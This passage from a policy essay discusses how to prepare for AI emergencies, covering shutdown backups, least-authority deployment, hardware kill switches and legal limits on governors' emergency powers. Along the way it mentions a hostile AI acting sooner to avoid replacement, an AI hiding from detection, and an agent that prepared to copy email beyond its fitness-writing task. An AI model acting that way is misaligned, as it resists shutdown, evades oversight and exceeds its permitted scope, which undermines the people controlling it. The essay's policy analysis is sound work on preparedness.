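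A backup is useful only if people can still operate it. If a hospital's staff haven't worked from paper records for ten years, having the forms in a cupboard won't help much. Regular practice takes time and money, and it is easy to cancel in a year without emergencies. Gradual dependence on AI can also make a shutdown more disruptive every year without anyone deciding that it should.

Operators can reduce the need for a large shutdown by limiting what an AI system can do. Stix and colleagues recommend that operators ask, before putting a system into use, whether it will work somewhere especially sensitive, whether it needs each tool and connection they plan to provide, and what is the least authority it needs for the task. These checks don't depend on knowing the system's aims, so they help whether it turns out to be hijacked, tampered with or badly trained.

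Gruetzemacher would also build limits into machines. Robots would stop unless people regularly renewed a secure authorisation, and people could shut down power plants by hand in a way that no software could prevent. These limits could preserve human control when other measures fail. But if the authorisation service broke down for an ordinary reason, robots that were working properly would stop too, perhaps in the middle of surgery. Each machine would need a safe way to stop, and some would need enough time for a person to take over.

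He hopes that better preparation will deter a hostile system by making it less confident of success, which is possible but speculative. He also notes that a system that expects people to replace it soon may take bigger risks, so a visible plan to shut it down could make it act sooner. Reducing harm from false alarms is a better reason to prepare, because it doesn't depend on what an AI system believes.

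### Limiting emergency powers

The other reply is to limit what officials can do in response to an alarm. The Cato Institute worries that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before there is any emergency. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. A governor facing a frightened public may want to be seen to act, whereas a manager may hold back to avoid blame for a false alarm.

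It proposes that legislators set rules now:

- **An objective trigger:** A governor would need verifiable findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's unexamined warning would not be enough.
- **Approval by the legislature:** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators ratified it.
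- **Limited scope and duration:** The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited their governors' powers only after governors had used them. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. The institute argues that such late reforms were needlessly partisan because people already knew whose decisions they were judging.

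There is a strong case for giving powers an expiry date, especially powers that nobody has used before. An objective trigger for using them is harder to write. Economic damage could serve as one, since officials can verify it, though only after it has happened. Stix and colleagues use it to separate minor incidents from those that threaten national security.

A trigger based on behaviour would work earlier but could be far too broad. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines loss of control to include cases where a system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The agent that prepared to copy email when it should have been writing about fitness would meet this definition. Such breadth may be acceptable for the bill's purpose of having the Department of Energy assess how likely such incidents are, but that agent's behaviour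 would be a poor reason to declare an emergency.

Requiring independent findings could also cause a dangerous delay. The Cato Institute says its reforms wouldn't prevent a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but the developer may be the only one with any evidence then. Legislators could let the governor take reversible measures on the developer's word, such as isolating one data centre for three days. An independent body would then have to confirm the threat before the governor could extend the order or do anything more drastic.

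The expiry date conflicts more directly with Gruetzemacher's rule, which keeps a hostile system contained until people verify that the threat has gone. The institute's scheme ends containment unless people produce new evidence that the threat remains. If a system is hiding successfully, there may be no evidence either way, in which case containment would continue under Gruetzemacher's rule but end under the institute's.

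Whether containment should continue by default depends on how much harm it does. Keeping one suspect data centre offline for another month is expensive for its owner, but its customers can usually move elsewhere, so it can reasonably stay off until investigators clear it. A regional internet shutdown harms millions of people every day and may kill some of them, so officials who want to continue it should have to show that the threat remains.
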